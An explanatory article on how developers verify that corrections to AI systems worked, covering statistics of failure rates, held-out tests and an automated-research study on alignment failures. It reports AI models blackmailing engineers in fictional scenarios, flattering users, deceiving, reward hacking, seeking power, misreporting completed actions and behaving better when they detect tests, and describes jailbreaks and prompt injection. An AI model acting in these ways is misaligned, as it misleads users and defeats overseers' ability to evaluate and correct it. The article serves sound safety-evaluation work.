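# Verifying that a correction to an AI system worked

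## What does it mean for a correction to an AI system to have worked?

An AI system sometimes does things that its developer does not want, such as stating falsehoods, helping with a crime, flattering its users or deleting a file that nobody asked it to delete. A correction is any change the developer makes to remove or reduce such a failure once somebody has found it. Verifying the correction means finding out how much of the failure is left and whether the change caused any damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "verification" for assessing whether a system works as specified. Verifying a correction is the part of that work that begins with a known failure, here called the target failure.

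Most of these AI systems are built on large language models, programs that generate text and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make them. A model contains a very large number of weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections between its processing units. Training repeatedly adjusts those weights using examples. Fine-tuning trains the model further on additional data to adapt it to a task or change its manner. In reinforcement learning, one method of fine-tuning, the model produces outputs, and the training procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalizes the others. The developer then builds a system around the model by adding a chat window, tools, filters and written instructions. A correction can change the model or any of these additions.

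### How a trained model differs from ordinary software

The logic of an ordinary program is written out in steps, so a programmer who finds the faulty line can rewrite it, reread it and explain why the error cannot recur. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) contrasts this with programs based on neural networks, where the output depends on the weights. A language model has no line of code that determines when it cites a court case, so the developer cannot inspect the repaired line and has to infer success mostly from behavior. One wrong output also does not prove that the program has a bug, because a statistical model cannot guarantee full accuracy. A claim that a failure is fixed therefore has to be about the failure rate, which is the share of trials on a stated set of inputs in which the failure occurs.

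In its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the AI developer Anthropic recommends running several trials, or attempts, per task because a model's outputs vary from run to run even when the input stays the same. If one answer after a correction is free of the error, the old system may also have avoided the error on some runs.

The third difference is that a change made for one purpose can alter behavior elsewhere. In one harmless case, models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began putting goblins into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward that was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality but also favored metaphors with creatures in them. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of the goblins. The remaining third appeared in conversations where the reward had never applied,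 and during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion with the setting on and off. Developers would have had little reason to test the other settings for goblins.

### The kinds of correction

Suppose a law firm uses an assistant built on a language model. A lawyer asks whether a landlord must return a deposit after a flood, and the assistant cites *Alder v. Quint Estates*, a decision that no court ever issued. There are many real examples. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York from June 2023, records ten fabricated cases that a lawyer had taken from ChatGPT. The developer of the firm's assistant could correct the problem in several ways, which differ in how much remains to be checked afterward.

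A return to an earlier version is the easiest correction to verify, because the developer already knows how that version behaves from its test results and records of use. The developer still has to confirm that every server now runs the old model, that the instructions and filters around it still suit it, and that the failure arrived with the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts how the company used this remedy in April 2025, after an update had made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The company first changed the model's instructions, then restored the earlier model over about 24 hours. Restoring an earlier version also discards whatever the update had improved, and it can't fix a failure that the model has had from the start, as is probably the case with invented citations.

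An added filter is a separate program that blocks bad inputs or outputs. The firm's filter might look up each cited case in a database of court decisions and delete those it cannot find. The model still invents cases as often as before, so the test should measure how many invented cases get past the filter and how many genuine ones it deletes because of an unusual abbreviation. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs past current safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, users can more easily remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

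Developers also add search tools so that the model consults sources before it answers, but models with these tools still hallucinate, meaning they present false content as fact. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in such legal research systems.

Changing an AI system's instructions is a quick and inexpensive way to correct it. Most systems place a text called the system prompt ahead of every conversation, and the developer can add a line to it such as "cite only cases that you have looked up". The model's weights don't change, so deleting the line undoes the correction. The developer needs to check whether the model follows the new line and what else the line affects. *SkillSecurer* (2026) tested repairs to the written instructions that AI agents load for particular tasks,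 and the number of failing runs fell from 13 of 30 to 3 of 30. One model behaved as before, although the new instruction was correct. In April 2026, a new instruction had an unintended effect on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic had told it to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing found no regression, meaning something the system did properly before a change and does worse after it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a broader set of tests, run after users had complained, found a 3 percent drop in the score on one test. The company withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

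To edit a model's weights, the developer directly calculates a small change to selected weights instead of running more training. This is meant to alter one behavior and leave the others alone, and the evidence that it does is fairly good, at least for code. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) repaired code-writing models one programming problem at a time, then measured how much their answers to unrelated problems changed. With the paper's own method, a textual similarity score fell by an average of 0.14 and 2.03 percent on the large models and 4.11 percent on a small one. The repairs also kept their advantage over rival methods when the test prompt used a phrasing that hadn't been used to make them.

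A related technique, activation patching, alters the signals inside the model while it runs, without changing the weights. *PatchBench* (2026) tests whether such a patch also stops close variants of the harmful prompt, such as a paraphrase or a translation, and whether harmless prompts that look similar still get a proper answer. Both tests would suit any narrow repair. An edit that removes *Alder v. Quint Estates*, for example, could fail by letting through *Alder v. Quint Holdings* or by suppressing a genuine decision with a similar name. *PatchBench* uses 400 failures that the model under repair had actually produced, since a prompt that the model already refuses offers nothing to repair.

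Retraining leaves the most to check. It can correct failures that no filter would recognize, but it may change weights throughout the model, and nobody can tell in advance what the model will learn from the examples. The most worrying evidence is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on many unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for this broad effect as contested. How common the effect is remains disputed too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) could reproduce it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and found that it appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. These experiments taught models bad behavior, whereas a correction is meant to teach good behavior, so they do not show that corrections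 commonly backfire. Their results still mean that the effects of training examples are not limited to the examples' subject, so a developer who retrains a model has to test well outside it.

In practice, developers combine these remedies. OpenAI responded to the goblin habit by retiring the Nerdy setting, removing the reward and filtering the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the habit came back in that model, and OpenAI suppressed it with an added instruction. When a developer makes several changes at once, a lower failure rate is evidence only for the combination, so the developer has to measure again after dropping any one of them.

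### Four claims behind "it is fixed"

Suppose the developer of the legal assistant chooses retraining. It fine-tunes the model on several hundred landlord-and-tenant questions, each paired with an answer that either cites real decisions or states that none were found. The developer then tells the firm that the problem is fixed, which can mean four different things.

Saying that a correction worked can mean that the reported failure no longer occurs. This can be checked by asking the new model the question about the flood and the deposit many times and comparing the results with a baseline, the same measurement made on the system before the correction. Without the baseline, a clean result is hard to interpret. If the old model invented a case in one run out of four, it would still produce three clean runs in a row about 42 percent of the time.

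The comparison also needs a grader, the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Anthropic advises grading the outcome as well as the agent's account of it, because a booking agent may say it has reserved a flight when the database has no reservation. Similarly, the legal assistant may say it has verified *Alder v. Quint Estates*, so the grader has to check the court records. Even a perfect score on this question is weak evidence that the correction worked, because the developer may have trained the model on this exact question.

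The lawyer more likely wants the second claim, that the whole class of cases fails less often. Testing it requires first defining the class. Charlotin records fabricated decisions, false quotations and misrepresented decisions separately, and a grader that only checks whether a case exists would pass a real case that held the opposite of what the assistant reports. The main check is a held-out test, whose inputs the developer used neither to make the correction nor to choose between versions of it. Some of those inputs should be out-of-distribution, meaning they differ in kind, not only in wording, from the training examples, such as criminal appeals, questions in French or requests for medical papers. If the assistant now invents cases in 1 percent of tenancy questions but still does in 11 percent of criminal ones, the developer has made a surface fix, which removes the failure on inputs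 resembling the reported ones and leaves it elsewhere. Anthropic faced the same question of scope when it set out to correct models that blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios, the subject of *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues.

Red-teaming and inspecting the model's internals can also help test this second claim. Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make the system fail. For example, a tester might reject every real case the assistant offers and demand a better one, until the assistant invents one. Inspecting the internals means looking for signs that whatever produced the failure is still there and could produce it again on prompts that no tester thought of.

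A third meaning is that nothing else got worse. The assistant can avoid inventing cases by never citing anything, and it would then get a perfect score on a test that counts only invented cases. So the developer also has to count the real, relevant decisions the assistant still finds, and measure its performance on work unrelated to citations. The usual way to check this is a regression evaluation, a fixed set of tests rerun after each change. Software engineers have long worked this way, and a solution passes SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI programming, only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that passed before.

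Nobody can establish this third claim in its literal form, though. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on tasks that were not necessarily harmful often shifted a model's scores for misaligned behavior. The size and direction of the shifts varied with the model and the category of behavior, so a handful of benchmarks would miss much of the change. A developer can honestly claim only that nothing on a stated list got worse by more than a stated amount.

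Last, "fixed" can mean that the improvement holds in real use. The firm's lawyers upload long contracts, change the subject halfway through a conversation and ask forty questions, and few test sets include conversations like that. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between results in tests before release and performance in practice. They also report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment. This is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. It can undermine all the checks made before release, because an assistant that cites carefully when a question looks like a test may be careless with a client's file.

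Observation after release tests this claim most directly, but it again depends on a grader. An invented case in a real memo counts as a failure only once somebody has looked it up. Charlotin's list had 1,398 court decisions in early May 2026, and the company Vaquill reported 2,184 on October 10. Those figures don't show a failure rate or whether assistants have got better or worse, because the list leaves out every fabrication that no court noticed, and there is no count of how often lawyers asked an assistant for a case and got a real one.

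## How many trials show that a failure has become rarer?

Unlike Charlotin's list, a developer's test of an assistant records how many questions the assistant answered. Suppose the developer of the legal assistant asks the old model 200 questions and finds an invented case in 12 of the answers, then asks the retrained model 200 questions and finds one in 3. The failure rate in these trials has dropped from 6 percent to 1.5 percent. But another 200 questions would have given somewhat different counts, so the developer needs to know how much of the drop could be luck.

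The statistical methods for deciding how many trials are needed are much older than language models, but developers have often published scores without using them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply them to tests of language models, and current practice largely starts from that paper. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The developer wants to know the failure rate in that population, which the test can only estimate.

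### The interval around a difference

Write p₁ and n₁ for the failure rate and the number of trials before the correction, and p₂ and n₂ for the same figures after it. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of the chance error in the difference between the two rates:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

The 95 percent confidence interval is then (p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × SE. If developers computed such intervals for many comparisons, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true difference.

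For the legal assistant, the terms under the root are 0.06 × 0.94/200 and 0.015 × 0.985/200, which gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The measured fall is 4.5 points, and the interval runs from 0.8 to 8.2 points. The interval excludes zero, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but the true fall could be less than one point.

The formula is only approximate when failures are as few as three. A rough check is to calculate how likely such an uneven split would be if the correction had done nothing. Each of the 15 failures would then be equally likely to come from either model, like a coin toss, and they would split 12 to 3 or more unevenly about 3.5 percent of the time. The improvement passes this check too, but narrowly.

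A developer can also use this calculation before the test to choose the number of trials. If the true rate falls from 6 to 1.5 percent, the developer needs about 276 trials on each model for an 80 percent chance of getting an interval that excludes zero. With 200, the chance is about two in three. Showing that a failure rate has halved takes many more trials when the failure is rare. For the same 80 percent chance, a fall from 6 to 3 percent takes about 750 trials on each model, and a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent takes about 4,700.

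### Ten wordings of one question

Suppose now that the 200 trials were really 20 questions, each in 10 wordings. A model that invents a case for one wording will often invent one for the next, so the tenth wording adds little information. If each question has m wordings and the results for any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√[ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

With 10 wordings and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is √3.7, or 1.92. The standard error rises from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the interval now runs from −2.6 to 11.6. The same 12 and 3 failures are now consistent with the correction having done nothing, because 200 trials of this sort carry about as much information as 54 unrelated ones.

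Real tests have the same problem. MGSM, a mathematics test, asks each of 250 questions in ten languages, and Miller found that allowing for this grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large. For DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, it was about three times as large, while for RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only a tenth. Miller's formula estimates the effect of the correlation from the scores, so a developer doesn't have to guess how strong the correlation is. *Acceptance Cards*, a proposal for judging corrections, includes a clustered test, which is a statistical test that allows for such groups.

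Asking the same question many times has a similar limit. In an example where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller calculates that collecting two answers to each question instead of one cuts the variance, the square of the standard error, by a third. Six answers cut it by five-ninths, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test, and only new questions reduce it. Repeating the same questions is enough only for the narrower claim that the reported failure is gone.

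Putting the same questions to both models usually makes the comparison more precise. Some questions are hard for any model, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the developer compares the two answers to each question. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the per-question differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. Suppose the old model fails 12 of 200 unrelated questions and the retrained model fails 3. If the old model also failed those 3, then 9 questions have improved and none has got worse, and the interval for the improvement narrows to between 1.6 and 7.4 percentage points. If the old model answered those 3 correctly, then 12 have improved and 3 have got worse. Pairing does not narrow the interval in that case, but it does identify three answers that the developer can read for signs of a regression.

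Miller recommends the paired comparison wherever feasible, and uses it to estimate that a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points. That estimate is probably too high for the case Miller describes. Miller assumes that the paired differences have a variance of 1/9, but if scores are evenly spread with a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1/12 and the test needs about 727 questions.

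### Variation between training runs

An interval computed from one retrained model leaves out the variation that comes from training itself. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are determined by a number called the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the seed matters. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on general question-and-answer data with all safety-related questions removed. They ran each training setup with five seeds and saved a copy of the model, or checkpoint, after each of five passes through the data. Together with further runs on answers that the Llama model had written itself, this produced 150 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and scored it by the share it fulfilled.

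In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced a model that fulfilled 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. The usual interval around a single score from 440 requests would be about 4 points either way, so a developer with only one run would have been too confident about the recipe's effect. Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested an unchanged model five times, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. But fine-tuning on the two ordinary datasets made both models more compliant in every case.

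These were small models, and the fine-tuning was not meant to correct anything, so the 9-point gap can't be used to estimate how much the results of a correction would vary in a large commercial model. How much the seed matters also depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know whether the model about to be released is better can test that model alone. But if the developer claims that these several hundred tenancy examples stop models from inventing citations, and plans to use them on the next model too, one successful run is weak evidence.

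Test settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, can also shift the result. Fraser and colleagues found that the fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier numbers, because this changes the behavior under test and can even increase the variation between questions.

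### Grader error

All these calculations take the grader's verdicts as correct. If the true failure rate is p, and the grader catches a share s of the real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the good answers, the measured rate is

sp + f(1 − p)

Suppose the grader catches 90 percent of invented cases and wrongly flags 2 percent of sound answers. If the true failure rate falls from 6 to 1 percent, the measured rate falls from 7.3 to 2.9 percent. The correction looks less effective than it was, and most of the answers still flagged after it are the grader's mistakes. Running more trials doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong figure more precise.

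Grading errors are more dangerous when they change along with the model. Suppose the retrained assistant has learned to add a confident note that it has checked every citation, and because of this note the grader catches only 45 percent of invented cases, down from 90 percent. The grader would then report half as many real failures even if the assistant invented as many cases as before.

Fraser and colleagues used a language model as their grader. Its agreement with human judgments had been 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is fairly high, but a single agreement figure doesn't separate missed failures from false alarms. A developer can estimate each by having people label a random sample of answers from both models, including answers the grader passed, without telling them which model wrote each answer.

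### Reporting the best of many attempts

Developers often try several versions of a correction and keep the one with the best score. That score is biased upward, because the chosen version probably scored best partly by luck.

Suppose a developer makes 20 versions that change nothing, so each still fails on 6 percent of questions. On a test of 200 questions, any one version has about a 4 percent chance of failing 6 times or fewer, which would look like a halving of the failure rate. The chance that at least one of the 20 gets such a result is 57 percent. With 150 useless versions, there is about a 24 percent chance that at least one fails no more than 3 times, the result that looked like a success at the start. These figures assume that the versions' results are independent. Versions tested on the same questions tend to do well or badly together, which makes a lucky result among them less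 likely than these figures suggest, but still more likely than with a single version.

Searches of that size happen. Anthropic's study of automated researchers, for example, took the best of about 150 methods. The remedy is to run the winner on a held-out test and report the held-out score.

### When the test finds no failures

If the retrained assistant invents nothing, the interval formula doesn't work, because a measured rate of zero gives a standard error of zero. An upper limit can instead be calculated from the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true failure rate is p. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result. The answer is close to 3/n, so statisticians call this the rule of three.

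| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million conversations at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A run of 300 trials without a failure can't exclude a failure rate of 1 percent, which would produce 10,000 invented cases in a million conversations. The real rate may be far lower, but the test provides no evidence of that. The upper limit rises to about 10 percent if the 300 trials are 30 questions in 10 wordings each, and every wording of a question gives the same result. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the limit.

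Large developers can detect much rarer failures by using records of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) expected to detect new kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT at rates as low as about 0.003 percent. The rule of three gives the same figure for 100,000 conversations without a failure.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

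*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use fewer trials for even rarer failures. A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time. The chance that a request produces the failure, which the paper calls the elicitation probability, is informative even when every answer in the test was safe. For example, a request that the model refuses 99 times in 100 still has a 1 percent chance of producing the failure.

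Their method begins by estimating the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating directly how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text. It converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and ranks the queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then

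log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest scores and extend it. The point where S equals one in 90,000 is the forecast for the most dangerous query among 90,000.

They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which is 1 minus the product of every (1 − p), where p is a query's chance of producing a failure. This can be high even when p is low for every query. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent.

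Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests to Anthropic's Claude models for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, including tests with as few as 100 queries, 72 percent did. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75 percent of cases.

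An estimate that may be off by up to a factor of ten is accurate enough for a developer deciding whether a rare danger deserves attention. It is too imprecise to show that a correction halved the danger, though it might show a thousandfold reduction.

Other methods make rare failures happen more often during the test, then adjust the estimate to account for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to answer a single query harmfully by steering it toward harmful answers and reweighting the results. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues split a rare event into a chain of more common steps, and estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 trials. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, so they caution against reading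 the results as failure rates in real use.

The forecast of Jones and colleagues likewise assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested this forecast on 85,601 real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

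That was a hard test, because each forecast was based on only 44 prompts and the range is of each model's worst case. In separate simulations with a similar score on one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. So the method does not always underestimate the danger, but with few prompts its forecasts can be far off.

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the worst underestimates to rare kinds of input. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts could not predict how the model would respond to an attack.

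A surface fix can create the same situation. Suppose the retrained legal assistant still invents criminal cases, and one question in 300 concerns criminal law. A sample of 44 questions would then have an 86 percent chance of including none about criminal law, in which case the forecast would reflect only behavior that the developer had already corrected.

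## How do held-out tests check that a correction generalizes?

Developers design held-out tests by choosing inputs that differ from the training examples in a known way. The correction to the legal assistant used several hundred tenancy questions, so a developer can test it by writing criminal questions instead of relying on a random sample that may contain none. The more the test questions differ from the tenancy questions, the better evidence a clean result is that the correction generalizes.

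### Tests at increasing distance

The held-out test closest to the reported question is a reworded version of it. The lawyer asked whether a landlord must return a deposit after a flood, so a tester might ask whether a tenant whose flat was under water can get her deposit back. If the assistant doesn't invent a case, the correction doesn't depend on the lawyer's exact words. It may still depend on the subject, because the model could have learned only to avoid citing anything when a question involves both floods and deposits.

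A tester can also keep the format of one short question and one answer but describe new situations, such as a broken boiler or an illegal sublet. If the assistant does well on these, that is evidence that it invents fewer cases when answering short tenancy questions in general.

A developer can test generalization further by changing the format. A lawyer might upload a forty-page lease and ask for a memo, or reject two answers and demand a third. A model can learn to be careful in short answers and still write memos as it did before, so the developer needs this test before claiming that the correction works for memos.

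To test the model in a new domain, evaluators ask it about criminal appeals or medical papers. Success in several unrelated domains supports the widest claim, that the model invents fewer sources whatever the subject.

The last step is to try the correction on a larger model. That model has different weights, so the developer has to repeat the training on it, and the result is evidence about the examples and the training procedure. Only a developer who plans to reuse the tenancy examples on a later model needs this test.

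A correction can pass a distant test but fail a nearer one. The assistant might stop inventing criminal cases in short answers but still invent tenancy cases in memos, so both tests are needed. Each test also needs its own baseline from the old model. If the old model never invented medical papers, passing that test doesn't show that the correction generalized.

### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

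Anthropic's August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested corrections at most of these distances, using AI agents to find the corrections. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and five of them worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result and posted the score on a leaderboard, which all five agents consulted before their next attempt. In most searches, the agents tried between 150 and 220 methods.

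For each of ten failures, the agents tried to improve the scores on three to five benchmarks that covered different versions of the problem. The benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into fulfilling a harmful request, disguised the requests by adding a string of text, using a role-play persona or rewriting them. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks and the model's starting scores, but the researchers never showed them the test questions. For each failure, the researchers also held out one more benchmark and didn't tell the agents which it was.

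Chen and colleagues required the hidden benchmark to share the other benchmarks' mechanism but differ in content. A model may lie because a user pressures it or because its instructions tell it to, and a correction for one may not help with the other. So they tested a correction for lying under pressure on new kinds of pressure. This makes a poor result easier to interpret, since a different cause of lying can't explain it, but a good result is no evidence about lying on instruction.

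The researchers also chose pairs of failure and model in which the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on each optimized benchmark. A higher score would have left little room for improvement, and a score near zero may mean that the model cannot do the task at all.

### The share of the gap closed

Each benchmark has a perfect score of 1. The study measures success by the share of the distance to that score that a correction covers:

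share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A share of 0 means no change, and a negative share means the model got worse. If the score is the proportion of answers without the failure, the share closed is the relative fall in the failure rate.

Suppose a correction to the legal assistant raises the proportion of sound answers from 50 to 90 percent on one benchmark, from 60 to 80 percent on another and from 20 to 28 percent on a third. The shares closed are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.47, but Chen and colleagues use the geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root:

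(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.34

The weak result on the third benchmark sharply lowers the overall score. If that benchmark had not improved at all, the score would have been zero, so an agent cannot score well by fixing one version of a failure and ignoring the rest.

The table shows the best score for each failure and what was new in the hidden benchmark. The researchers later repeated the training on a larger model, and the table also shows how much larger it was.

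| Failure | Gap closed on optimized benchmarks | What was new in the hidden benchmark | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal) | 96% | Text-adventure choices between reward and ethics | 2× |
| Deception (stating what the model knows to be false) | 82% | A different incentive to deceive | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent that uses tools | 2× |
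| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks and another grader | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, and new occupations | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation, the EU's GDPR | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from the same benchmark | 4.7× |
| Hallucination (claims that a given source does not support) | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency | 2.7× |
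| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | A new dataset with repeated pushback | 2× |

The percentages come from the benchmarks that the agents were optimizing, and each is the best of many attempts, so luck has inflated them somewhat. Even with that inflation, the best correction for sycophancy closed only about a quarter of the gap. The hidden tests also varied a great deal in how much they differed from the benchmarks. The one for power seeking used the same benchmark with different games, while the one for prompt injection required the model to resist hidden instructions while working as an agent.

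The researchers stored the hidden data under a separate user account that the agents' processes had no permission to read. The scoring program returned only overall numbers. Another copy of Claude read the code of every method before training and rejected any that used benchmark data. A check excluded methods that seriously damaged general abilities.

For all ten failures, the method that topped the leaderboard then beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If each method had been equally likely to help or to hurt, ten successes would happen about one time in a thousand. This is good evidence that optimizing several benchmarks usually produces some improvement beyond them, though it doesn't show how large the improvement was for any one failure.

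### When a hidden benchmark becomes a validation set

To pick one method per failure for further testing, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods on each leaderboard and chose the one with the highest score on the hidden benchmark. That choice made the hidden benchmark a validation set, meaning data that a developer uses to choose between versions, so it was no longer a held-out test of the chosen method.

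Choosing the best of several versions tends to bias the winner's score upward, because the winner is likely to have been lucky, though the bias is smaller when there are few candidates. Suppose several methods would each give sound answers to 80 percent of all possible questions, and the developer tests them on 200. If chance affects each score independently, the best of three scores will be about 2.4 points too high on average, and the best of 150 more than 7 points too high. Choosing among a few finalists therefore did little harm here, but the winner's score on the hidden benchmark was no longer unbiased.

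The researchers used an automated audit as a held-out test. In this kind of audit, one AI model holds many varied conversations with another to draw out misbehavior, and a grader scores the transcripts. They ran it with Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and grader. For each failure, they gave Sonnet a description of the mechanism and told it to invent a new scenario, so the audit shared neither its scenarios nor its format with the benchmarks. Sonnet rated the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 to 10, with 10 being the worst. In conversations of one, three and five turns, models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and length.

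The improvements varied more than the benchmark scores would suggest. In three-turn audits, the average rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86 percent of the way to the best possible rating. The rating for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28 percent of the way, although that correction had closed 82 percent of the gap on its benchmarks. A rating from 1 to 10 is not a failure rate, so the audit and benchmark percentages are only roughly comparable. But the difference is large enough that a developer with only the benchmark results would have greatly overestimated the deception correction.

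Near the top of the leaderboard, higher benchmark scores also stopped predicting better audits. For deception, a method from the middle of the ranking got an audit rating of 5.4, no worse than the winner's 5.7. A method from the bottom got 8.1, worse than no training, even though it had slightly improved the benchmark score. Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the flattening. The benchmarks may stop being informative above a certain score, the small models may already be nearly as safe as they can get, or the gains may continue too slowly to detect with four audited methods per failure.

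In two extra searches, the researchers accepted only methods that a grader considered unusual. For power seeking, the best unusual method and the best ordinary one both closed 41 percent of the gap, but the unusual one was far safer in the audit. For sycophancy, the unusual method scored higher on the benchmark, 34 percent against 23, but did worse in the audit, where it barely improved on the untrained model. Two comparisons are too few to show how often a benchmark and an audit rank methods differently, but they are reason enough to keep a different kind of test for the end.

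### Larger models

The researchers also used each chosen method to train a larger model, between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the first. The improvement on the hidden benchmark carried over in all ten cases, and in the audits the trained models were rated at least as safe as the untrained ones. The researchers had already used the hidden benchmark to help choose these methods, so a method that happened to suit its particular questions could have kept some of that advantage on the larger model, a problem that doesn't affect the audit results.

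The largest of these models had 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. But the agents were optimizing the score on Petri, the audit that had served as the final test in the main study, so the 65 percent is not a held-out result.

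### Why one benchmark was not enough

To test whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, Open Prompt Injection. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. They also tested it on two sets of attacks from an online game called Tensor Trust, which the agents would normally have optimized for as well. The method widened the gap by 11.9 percent on one set and closed 2.0 percent of it on the other. The researchers concluded that the method had learned surface features of a single benchmark.

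The same method nevertheless closed 69.4 percent of the gap on InjecAgent, the benchmark for tool-using agents that the main study had kept hidden. If InjecAgent had been the only held-out test, the correction would have appeared to generalize very well. It failed on attacks that seem closer to the training benchmark than InjecAgent is. A single held-out test can therefore make a correction look more or less general than it is, and a developer has little way of knowing beforehand which test will expose the weakness.

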